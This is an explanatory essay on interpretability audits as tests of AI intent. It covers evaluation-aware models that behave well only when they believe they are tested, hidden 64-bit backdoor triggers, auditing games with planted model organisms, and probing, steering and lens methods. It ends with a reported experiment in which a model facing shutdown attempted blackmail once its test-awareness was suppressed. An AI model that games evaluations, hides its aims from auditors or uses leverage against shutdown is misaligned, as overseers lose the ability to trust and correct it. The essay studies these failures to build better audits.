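# Interpretability audits as tests of AI intent, and how the audits themselves can be validated

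## The choice between testing behaviour and reading intent

An interpretability audit investigates an AI model for undesired aims, drawing part of its evidence from the model's internal workings. Most safety testing relies on behavioural tests, in which evaluators choose inputs for a model and score it using only its outputs as evidence. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of an interpretability audit by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described behavioural tests as the bulk of safety testing at the time. Interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, offers additional evidence, and its advocates hope to learn from it what a model is trying to do.

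That hope depends on defining "alignment" by intent. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this property "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. A human assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant sincerely thought the employer liked apples, whereas an excellent shopper who secretly plans to use the employer's money for other purposes is not.

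Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system. He also warned against fixing this by equating a system's aim with whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not set out to maximise it. So a developer cannot determine a model's aim by looking up its training objective.

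### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a company has two language models, A and B, and a set of test inputs T. Model A gives helpful answers because it wants to help. Model B has some other aim, but it expects inputs like those in T to come from evaluators, and it answers them helpfully because evaluators release models that do. Both models give the same answer to every input in T.

A behavioural score depends only on those answers. It might be a count of harmful replies, a human judge's rating, or a grade from another AI that reads the transcripts. Identical transcripts yield identical scores, and a better judge would not help because there is no difference to find. The result is equally likely whether the company is looking at A or at B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test does not change the evaluator's odds.

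In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 900 resemble A, 50 resemble B, and 50 misbehave openly. A good behavioural test is worth running because it removes the 50 open offenders. But the 50 models that resemble B are still among the 950 that pass, so their share rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. The odds of A against B remain 18 to 1 because the test removes neither kind.

Enlarging T helps up to a point. If the difference in aim matters in practice, A and B must behave differently on some input, and an evaluator who finds that input will catch B. But B's good conduct depends on whether an input looks like a test, so the evaluator needs one that B takes for the real thing, and no finite set of inputs can establish what a model does on all the others. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage. Developers need an AI to reject catastrophically dangerous options but cannot safely test for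 that directly, and Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, treats this as the most fundamental problem of the field.

Behavioural tests are still useful for some purposes. Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, accepted them for measuring what a model *can* do and worried only about using them to test alignment. A model that conceals a skill has to keep failing while developers train it on tasks that need the skill, and that training corrects the failures. Concealing an aim is much easier. Model B already gives the answers that training rewards, so training has no failures to correct.

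### Scoring the motive

Rewriting the score sheet to give one point if the model answered because it wants to help, and zero otherwise, doesn't solve the problem. The new sheet would separate A from B perfectly, but to fill it in, the tester has to know why each model answered, which is what the test was meant to determine.

The available shortcuts do not solve this problem. The tester can ask the models about their motives, but B will give the same answer as A. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compared this method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Amodei wrote that the way they answer may reveal something, but that the method is plainly unreliable. The tester can instead train a classifier on examples of sincere and insincere models, but the same difficulty arises when someone has to decide which examples to label sincere.

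An *intent oracle* is a hypothetical procedure that correctly reports what a system is trying to do. Any test that awards points for motives assumes one, whether or not its designers mention it. Evaluators must therefore choose between scoring behaviour, which lets a model with bad aims pass by imitating good behaviour, and scoring intent, which assumes an oracle that would make the rest of the test unnecessary.

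Such an oracle would be very useful. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an essay on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, considers a more modest tool, a reliable lie detector. The essay argues that if a developer's alignment evaluations were otherwise comprehensive, the detector would let the developer check for alignment with confidence. Alignment would then become close to ordinary engineering, in which people find failures, correct them and try again.

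### The case for looking inside

A language model is a neural network, which processes an input through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the vectors that each layer computes while the network processes an input. A developer can record all these numbers. An *internal reading* is a statement about a model's goal, belief or motive that someone infers from them, such as that the model believed a certain prompt was a test.

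The argument for internal readings starts from the fact that A and B would act differently somewhere outside T. If both run the same code, that difference has to lie in their weights. And if B helps *because* it takes an input for a test, then something in B has to register the apparent test and feed into the choice of answer. This happens on the test inputs themselves, where the answers give nothing away. So the activations of the two models may differ on T even though their outputs agree. (Noticing a test is not damning on its own. A may notice it too. What an auditor would need to find is that in B the noticing drives the answer.)

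Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, summarised the usual argument in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda wrote that a sophisticated deceiver can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but that faking its internal processing seems much harder. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of detecting tendencies to deceive or seek power.

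*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) comes closest to the two-model example. It compares the worrying kind of AI to a corporate spy who does the job well while pursuing a private agenda, and points out that a model could learn the same behaviours for some other reason. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Samuel Marks expects little from interpretability on problems that ordinary machine learning handles well, and more where something structural limits the data or the ability to judge behaviour. Telling A from B is a very clear example of a problem with such a limit.

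Still, the argument shows only that the numbers differ somewhere. It does not show that the difference takes the form of a goal, or that a person could find it and name it correctly. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training, whether or not it represents the objective internally. On their definition, two models that behaved alike in every possible setting would have the same objectives, and A and B count as different only because they behave differently outside T.

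### The reply: someone must show that the reading is right

Nanda once believed the argument for looking inside models, but now rejects it because he thinks it applies a double standard. People who make the argument recognise the deep flaws of behavioural tests but assume that internal methods have no flaws as deep. Nanda thinks the tools for reading internals have enough inherent error to rule out very confident conclusions, even about a model that doesn't try to disguise its processing. He would still use them alongside other methods, since their errors may not coincide.

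Suppose an auditor finds a pattern in B's activations and labels it "expects a test", probably because the pattern grows strong on inputs that look like evaluations. Anthropic describes interpreting the units its researchers extract from activations in this way, by inspecting the contexts in which each unit is active. The auditor can also suppress the pattern and see whether B's answers change. This is a real advance on plain testing, because an intervention can bring out answers that no ordinary prompt would. Yet the first check matches part of the network against inputs, and the second relies on a change in the output. The support for a reading may therefore still be behaviour, collected from a wider range of experiments.

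Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many humans can understand if it is to convince enough people. It gives the example of a deception detector that fires more strongly when researchers offer an AI a fake chance to escape, although the AI does nothing visibly wrong. Redwood doubts that this signal would persuade decision-makers to take any costly step, even if the detector had very good theoretical and empirical support.

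This objection is about persuasion, and a reading can be true without persuading anyone. But a developer who wants to certify a model needs evidence that outsiders will accept, so the objection fully applies to certification. Redwood still sees uses for internal methods. They might lead auditors to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or help show whether dangerous aims lay behind an act of sabotage after it happens.

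### What an audit would have to supply

Marks and colleagues define an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing undesired objectives. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviours using Model Diffing* (2026) instead describes the task as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended *behaviours*. An auditor who discovers that B gives sabotaged code on some rare prompt has found a hidden behaviour, but must still infer whether B has a hostile aim or a quirk left over from training.

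For an interpretability audit to do the work of an intent oracle, three things have to hold:

1. *Correctness.* When the auditor reports that a model has a certain aim, the model has it.
2. *Coverage.* When a model has a bad aim, the auditor does not miss it.
3. *Verifiability.* Someone who does not already know the model's aim can establish both correctness and coverage.

An audit can be right every time it accuses a model and still miss many bad ones. Suppose an auditor examines the 950 models in the invented population that passed the behavioural test, and never accuses an innocent one. If the audit catches 40 of the 50 models like B, 910 models get a clean report and 10 of those are bad, about 1.1%. If it catches only 10, 940 get a clean report and 40 of those are bad, about 4.3%. A clean report looks the same in both cases, so how far to trust it depends on the detection rate, which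 has to be measured on models whose aims are already known.

Scoring an audit method requires *ground truth*, an independently established correct answer. Tests of intent don't come with ground truth the way arithmetic tests do, so researchers create it by building a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known undesirable property. A description of that property, called the *planted behaviour*, serves as the answer key. In an *auditing game*, investigators who have not seen the key look for the planted behaviour or objective, and the people who hold the key grade them. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, for example, is a set of 56 model organisms with 14 different hidden behaviours, all trained not to disclose these behaviours when an auditor asks directly.

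Auditing games are useful because they make verification practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, treats them as a stress test of a key assumption behind model evaluation, that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment. Hubinger had already pointed out that an auditing game tests whether a tool can tell models apart, not how well anyone understands a particular model. He also thought it very unclear what a proof that one understands a model would look like. Nanda's team has since taken a more modest approach, which Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). It now grounds its research in objective proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal and let researchers check whether a method works.

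When a company is about to release a model, there is no known answer against which to check an audit of the model's aims. A detection rate from model organisms carries over only if the aims that arise in ordinary training resemble the planted ones in whatever respects the tool depends on. Even in an auditing game, the claim that the model has the planted aim needs some justification. Marks and colleagues note that developers can train a model to show specific behaviours but lack control over what objectives it learns in the process. A red team that wants to plant an aim therefore has to check whether it succeeded, which is a version of the auditor's problem, before the game can begin.

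## What access to the weights changes in principle

Several papers from 2026 formalize the argument about models A and B, and one concludes that no procedure can fully certify alignment. Whether these results apply to an interpretability audit depends on whether their proofs still hold when the auditor has the weights. Many of the proofs treat the model as a black box, which an evaluator can query but not open, so they may not carry over. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, a paper on how many queries various problems require, gives the general rule. A fast method that uses only queries also works for someone who has a compact description of the function, but a proof that every query-only method is slow does not show that the problem is slow for that person.

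### Finite tests cannot separate some models

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, asked when a behavioural test can identify what lies behind good behaviour. In this setting a hypothesis, θ, describes how a model acts in every possible interaction, and may include the objectives behind its actions. A test E exposes a finite set of histories, each an alternating sequence of inputs and responses. The model may also pick up a signal z that correlates with being tested, such as a familiar prompt format. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

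1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set of tested histories.
2. Some hypotheses describe models whose behaviour can depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, prescribe the same behaviour on the tested histories and different behaviour on some others.

It follows that no behavioural test confined to those histories can tell θ from θ′. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of a tested history h with inputs o₁, o₂, … and responses a₁, a₂, …:

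P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) · ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | history so far) · π_θ(aᵢ | history so far, oᵢ, z)

Only the last factor, the model's probability of giving each response, depends on the hypothesis, and the third assumption makes it the same for θ and θ′. Every tested history is therefore equally likely under both, and so is any score that an evaluator computes from the histories.

The proof is valid, but it does little more than restate the third assumption, and it doesn't need the second. Without z, the same steps show that a finite test cannot distinguish two models that differ only on untested inputs, even if neither model can recognise a test. A model's ability to recognise tests matters in practice because, as with model B, more tests of the same kind may never reach the inputs on which the model misbehaves.

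The paper illustrates this with a toy simulation in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut when they are not. Over 100,000 test episodes, the two agents failed at almost identical rates, 0.009% and 0.008%. In deployment, where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.4%.

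Santos-Grueiro also trained a switch of this kind into a small open-weight language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a refusal label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and a compliance label when the prompt announced deployment. With the original system prompts, it chose the intended label on every held-out request. With reworded system prompts, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and only one of those was a compliance label. So the model had learned to respond to specific wording rather than to a general idea of being tested. The experiment shows that a developer can easily train such a switch on purpose, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

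One result in the paper is that a model that cannot tell tests from deployment cannot behave differently in the two. The gap between its behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I), where I is the information, measured in nats, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. Behavioural testers can lower this bound by making tests more realistic, but it falls slowly. Even 0.005 nats of information, or about 0.007 bits, allows a gap of 10 percentage points.

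None of this limits an auditor who can read the model, because the theorem's first assumption fails for someone with the weights. In the grid example, the second agent's rule is to take the shortcut when guardrail density falls below 0.9, and anyone who read that rule would see the problem without running an episode. In the first version of the paper, Santos-Grueiro expressly made no claims about internal representations or model intent. A later version describes interpretability as necessary for narrowing down the hypotheses that fit a model's behaviour, but does not prove anything about how well it would work.

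### A trigger of 64 bits

A model's weights determine its response to every possible input, or the probabilities of its responses if it samples them. An auditor with the weights therefore has all the information about those responses, but extracting the relevant part may take far too long. The weights do not determine what new tools, stored notes or further training the model will be given, and any of these can change what it does.

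Suppose model B behaves well unless 64 particular bits of its input, about eight characters of text, match a secret pattern. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An evaluator who tried a million per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Using earlier results to choose the next query would not help, because every wrong pattern produces the same good behaviour. A billion different guesses would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including the right one.

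Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random queries an evaluator needs to find an input that contains a trigger. If a fraction ε of test inputs contain one, the evaluator needs 1/ε queries on average, and about 3/ε for a 95% chance of success. At one input in 1,000, this comes to 1,000 and 2,996 queries, which is feasible, but at one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ random sampling has practically no chance of finding a trigger.

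Query access also limits what a developer can prove to others. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious*, a paper in complexity theory, points out that if a verifier can only query a function, no reasonably short exchange can convince them that it is zero everywhere. If "zero" means "behaves well", even a developer who knows that a model has no trigger has no short way to prove it to a regulator who can only send the model prompts.

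Access to the weights can make the pattern much easier to find. If the network stores the pattern and compares it with the input bit by bit, an auditor who finds the comparison can read off all 64 values. Even a partial view of the mechanism helps. For example, the network might check the eight bytes separately, with an internal unit for each byte that becomes active when that byte is correct. The activations would then reveal each correct byte, even though the outputs reveal nothing until all eight are right. The auditor can try the 256 possible values of the first byte while watching its unit, then do the same for each remaining byte, which takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 runs.

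But a network does not have to store its trigger so conveniently. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes the general problem. Deciding whether a list of bits contains a 1 is trivial when the whole list can be read. If the list is exponentially long and only a small circuit that computes its entries is available, the task becomes Circuit Satisfiability, which is *NP-complete*. For the 64-bit trigger, the weights serve as the circuit, and the list has one entry per pattern, with a 1 wherever the model misbehaves. Anyone can quickly check a proposed trigger by running the model on it, but nobody knows a method that solves Circuit Satisfiability quickly in every case, and most experts believe that none exists.

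How much the weights help can depend on small details of the design. In one of Srivastava's constructions, an input has two parts, x and p, and the model misbehaves when f(p) = x. The function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Whoever deploys the model holds the key and can use it to turn any x into a trigger, while an efficient black-box tester has almost no chance of finding one. Srivastava notes that the proof fails if the tester can compute f, because the tester could then choose any p and calculate the matching x. An auditor with the weights could do the same, provided they can find where the network computes f.

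A small change restores the difficulty if the model instead stores a fixed number y and misbehaves when f(p) = y. The auditor can then find this condition and perhaps see what behaviour it triggers, but cannot efficiently find an input that meets it. For some choices of f, the auditor cannot even tell whether such an input exists. In practice, finding such a condition would be reason enough to reject the model. It is harder to show that a network with no visible condition of this kind doesn't contain one in a less recognisable form.

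### Limits that remain when the auditor has the weights

Agarwal, an independent researcher, makes the broadest claim in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026), arguing that no verification procedure can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a general one certifies every aligned system and covers every possible input, and a tractable one has a running time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. A procedure can have any two of these properties. The first version, from March 2026, bases the argument on three barriers: the complexity of verification, the impossibility of identifying internal goals from behaviour, and the limits of finite evidence. The May revision, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, keeps only the complexity and finite-evidence barriers.

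An auditor who holds the weights still faces the full complexity barrier, because the proofs behind it assume that the verifier has the network. A feedforward network passes its input once through a fixed series of layers. Deciding whether such a network satisfies an alignment property on every input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as Circuit Satisfiability. For Turing-complete architectures, which can run any computer program, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Agarwal builds on earlier work, chiefly a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues about neural networks and Rice's 1953 theorem about computer programs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, surveys related results, including a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer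 can take exponential amounts of memory.

Agarwal's hardness claim is too broad, because it covers any non-trivial property of what a network computes. "The output is positive when every input is zero" is a non-trivial property, and one run of the network settles it. The hardness applies to properties that require a search over many inputs. The conclusion that no polynomial-time verifier exists for feedforward networks depends on P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete assume unlimited precision or unlimited text to work on. A deployed model with a fixed context window and finite precision has a finite number of possible inputs, so the question about its responses to them is decidable, though checking them all would take impractically long.

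The finite-evidence barrier is much weaker for an auditor with access to the weights. Agarwal argues that a verifier with limited time can evaluate a system at only finitely many points, which cannot settle a property of an infinite domain. The paper's running example has a hidden threshold τ. For the worst placement of τ, a sound, deterministic verifier that makes n queries has a miss rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), or 0.05% after 999 queries. This bound holds for a verifier who can only make queries, but one with access to the parameters can look up τ.

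The first version lists finite evaluation as an assumption and mistakenly claims that it follows from polynomial running time. A program can do more with weights than run the model on sample inputs. Agarwal's own experiment, for example, uses interval bound propagation, which takes a whole range of inputs, calculates the range of values each layer could produce, and gives a guaranteed bound on the output. On a small network, this method certified a region covering 49% of the inputs of interest without testing its infinitely many points one at a time.

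The barrier that Agarwal dropped is the one closest to the problem of reading intent. It relied on the fact that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, and rewiring the next layer to match, changes the internal activations but not the outputs. Agarwal concluded in the first version that two networks with identical outputs on every input could differ in alignment. But that version also required alignment to depend only on what a system computes, regardless of how its parameters are arranged, so two such networks cannot differ in alignment. Nor could only one of them become dangerous when conditions changed, since the new conditions would be further inputs on which the two still agree. The argument would need a notion of intent that goes beyond how a model is disposed to behave, and reordering neurons is unlikely to change intent.

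### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

Großmann points out that the hardness results describe worst cases. An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some networks, but it doesn't show which networks those are or whether training tends to produce them.

The network in Agarwal's experiment has two inputs and one layer of 32 units, and the property to be verified is that its output stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. A short program could check this exactly. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output changes linearly, so its lowest value lies at a corner, and the program would only need to check the corners. Agarwal used interval bound propagation, an approximate method, which could not certify the whole square. He takes this as confirmation of the finite-evidence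 theorem, but it shows only that this method failed on this network.

Large language models are much harder to check than this, and no comparable count of pieces makes them easy. Still, there are reasons to expect model B to be easier to catch than the worst case. A 64-bit trigger that never appears in use does no harm unless someone knows the pattern. If B misbehaves whenever it classifies an input as real use, its condition has to hold on many real inputs, and some part of the network has to detect a broad situation rather than one arbitrary string. Evaluators struggle with B because their test inputs don't look real, not because they have 10¹⁹ patterns to try. The worst case is a better guide when a skilled saboteur may have designed the model to resist inspection.

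### Telling activations apart and knowing what they mean

In Srivastava's analysis, an auditor with access to the model's internals no longer has to stumble on a trigger, but is limited by how accurately the internals can be read. The analysis uses a *probe*, a classifier that uses the internals to detect whether an input activates the hidden condition. The probe's quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time both on inputs that activate the condition and on inputs that don't has γ = 0.8. The number of samples needed to estimate the risk in deployment grows as 1/γ², so a drop in γ from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies it by 16.

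This framing is reasonable, but the theorem gives little support for probes. Srivastava lets the white-box evaluator, but not the black-box evaluator, sample real deployment inputs. With γ = 0.8, the theorem's formula implies that the white-box evaluator needs about 61,700 samples to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. An evaluator who had no probe but could score the model's outputs on deployment inputs would need about 740.

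The derivation also contains an error. Suppose that triggers make up 10% of deployment inputs, always cause harm, and are the only cause of harm, so the true risk is 10%. With the same probe, Srivastava's formulas would put the risk at about 1.2%, even with unlimited samples.

Whether or not the proof holds, the theorem assumes that the probe's sensitivity and specificity are known. Measuring them requires ground truth about when the hidden condition is active, which an auditor of a new model lacks.

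Santos-Grueiro's later version has a related gap. Santos-Grueiro correctly observes there that internal evidence can separate two models with matching responses if their activations follow different distributions on some tested inputs. But a model and a copy with two neurons swapped also meet this condition, even though they respond identically to every input. So different activations need not mean different aims, and more than one account of what the activations represent may fit them.

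## How a goal is read from a model's internals

One of the model organisms in AuditBench is sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation, and its trainers taught it not to admit this. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a tool that listed concepts active inside the model, including AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The auditor then questioned the model about AI policy until the model's answers showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

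An auditor needs a method to translate activations into a phrase such as "criticism of regulation". Every such method relies at some point on human-supplied labels or on the model's outputs, which limits what it can establish about the model's goal.

Most of the methods start from a vector called the residual stream. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one such vector for each token position. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to give every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. An auditor can copy the vector, written h below, at any layer.

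### Linear probes

A linear probe turns h into a single score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, and b is a constant. A researcher records h for each text in a collection, labels each text "yes" or "no", and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels. If h had only two entries, 1.5 and 0.5, and the fitted values were w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The usual conversion to a probability makes that an 82% chance of "yes".

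The probe's meaning comes entirely from its training labels. A person can read a text and label it as critical of regulation, but labelling a *model* as opposed to regulation is as hard as labelling it sincere or insincere. The researcher could instead label each example by what the model said next, but the resulting probe would only predict behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that probes may also recover information that a model encodes but does not use. For example, a model counting the paragraphs in a newspaper column may still encode the columnist's tone, and a probe for tone would then work well even though tone doesn't affect the count.

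### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks activations into a long list of *features* without being told what they are. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the computation is:

c = ReLU(M h + b)

ĥ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

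Each feature fᵢ is a direction, stored as a row of the table M, and cᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the active features. Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α (c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by α, penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at once. Cunningham and colleagues allowed more features than h has entries, because a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

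Suppose h = (3, 4) and α = 0.2. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild h exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The single feature (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it exactly with strength 5, for a lower loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Reducing that strength to 4.9 lowers the loss further, to 0.99, because the penalty on strength falls by 0.02 and the error adds only 0.01. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) discusses this shrinkage and notes that sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild activations perfectly. An auditor who looks only at the features cannot see what the autoencoder leaves out.

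The features have no labels at this point. Cunningham and colleagues named them automatically. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a feature was active and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. A description of "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

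These names summarise the texts on which a feature is active, and may not describe what the model uses the feature for. One feature in the study was active on apostrophes, except those in words like "I'll" and "don't", which other features covered. Removing it mainly made a following "s" less likely. The naming procedure did not use this evidence about the feature's role.

Some distinctions may be lost before features are named. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Suppose an auditor collects texts in which the model agrees with every criticism of regulation it writes. Training may then produce one feature for both writing the criticism and agreeing with it.

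### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and returns a ranked list of tokens. For the model that opposes regulation, the list might contain "overreach" while the model is writing something bland. In AuditBench, Anthropic kept only the positions where the middle layer's scores differed markedly from the final layer's, because there the lens could show something that the output does not.

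The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network and less so earlier on. Gurnee and colleagues correct for it with the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a tiny change to the vector at layer ℓ alters the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

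lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model normally does, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens.

This method needs no human labels, because the words come from the model's vocabulary. It still depends on behaviour, since a word ranks high if the activation would, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to output that word now or later. The reading therefore depends on what similar activations would lead the model to output elsewhere, rather than on what it outputs this time. The method is also limited to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

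### Steering vectors

An auditor can also change activations and see what the model writes. A *steering vector* is the difference between the average activation on one set of examples and the average on a contrasting set:

v = mean(h on honest examples) − mean(h on dishonest examples)

While the model generates text, the auditor replaces h with h + kv, where k sets the strength. Anthropic's tool in AuditBench computes the difference at the last token of each example, adds the vector at every position in one layer, and shows the auditor the normal and steered replies together. A second version contrasts opening words that tend to draw out confessions with ordinary ones.

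Choosing the examples used to compute the steering vector v requires someone's judgement. If the honest examples also happen to be more apologetic, v will contain apology as well as honesty. Steering with v only produces more text from the model, so an auditor still has to interpret behaviour, though ordinary prompting might not have produced that behaviour.

Anthropic found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. A confession under steering could therefore come from a hidden aim or from a steering vector that makes confessions more likely whether or not they are true.

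### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Despite the name, it is not an intent oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to read. They ran the original model on a text, copied some of its activations, and wrote the copy a prompt containing the layer number, a row of question marks and an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each question mark, they added one copied activation v to the reader's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

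h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They then trained the reader on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions concerned a system prompt, the instructions that set up a conversation. For example, the original model might be told to adopt a certain personality, and the reader would have to say what tone the assistant takes. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. The rest asked for the tokens just before or after the passage the activations came from, which provides unlimited training data without human labels.

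In all these examples, the correct answer comes from a text or from a label that someone gave the text. The questions closest to being about aims are about a persona the model was instructed to adopt. If the reader later reports that a model opposes regulation when nobody instructed the model to, the reader is generalising beyond its training.

Karvonen and colleagues show that some generalisation of this kind happens. To test whether such readers simply reconstruct the input text, the researchers trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people and then gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the readers were right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the prompt did not contain the answers, the readers must have picked up some information that came from the weights.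 But the test covered facts the models had learned about other people, not the models' own aims.

The readers are also often wrong. They are not trained to express uncertainty, so they produce a fluent answer even when they have little evidence. They also do not show how they reached it, which makes their claims about a model's goal hard to check.

### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

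Another group of methods traces a particular output back to what it depended on. The auditor first chooses a measure of the output, L. If the model has to say whether it supports a bill, L might be the logit for "no" minus the logit for "yes". *Gradient attribution* scores each part of the input by how much L would change if that part changed slightly.

*Activation patching* tests a part of the network directly. The auditor runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records the change in L. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another, with the two names swapped in the second sentence. L measured how strongly the model preferred the correct recipient. Replacing the activation of a component that carries the relevant information about the names should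 shift that preference.

Patching every component this way takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient:

estimated effect of n = (n in second run − n in first run) · ∂L/∂n

This *attribution patching* needs only two forward runs and one backward pass through the network, but its estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a component has the value 0 in the first run and 3 in the second, and L rises only by the amount that the component exceeds 1. Real patching changes L by 2, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the gradient at 0 is zero.

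*Relevance patching* replaces the gradient used in attribution patching with a coefficient from another technique, which passes the output score back through the layers under rules designed to reduce noise and keep the total constant. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of real patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

All these methods need an output to explain, and the patching methods also need a pair of prompts. All of them return scores rather than sentences. An auditor could not conclude from the scores alone that a model opposes regulation, but the scores could help show whether its answer about a bill depended on the bill's contents or on the fact that the bill regulates AI.

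In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used at most four of ten named fields, such as an estimate of risk or a setting for human oversight. Gradient scores tended to track the fields that determined the decision, while other readouts mostly reflected which fields were in the input and their values. A readout can therefore describe a model's input correctly but reveal little about why the model gave its answer.

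### What the Jacobian lens says about goals

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the concepts their lens finds affect the model's behavior. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the activation's "Soccer" component for a "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby".

They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds representations the model uses when it reports what it is thinking of.

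The researchers then applied the lens to a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", along with "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

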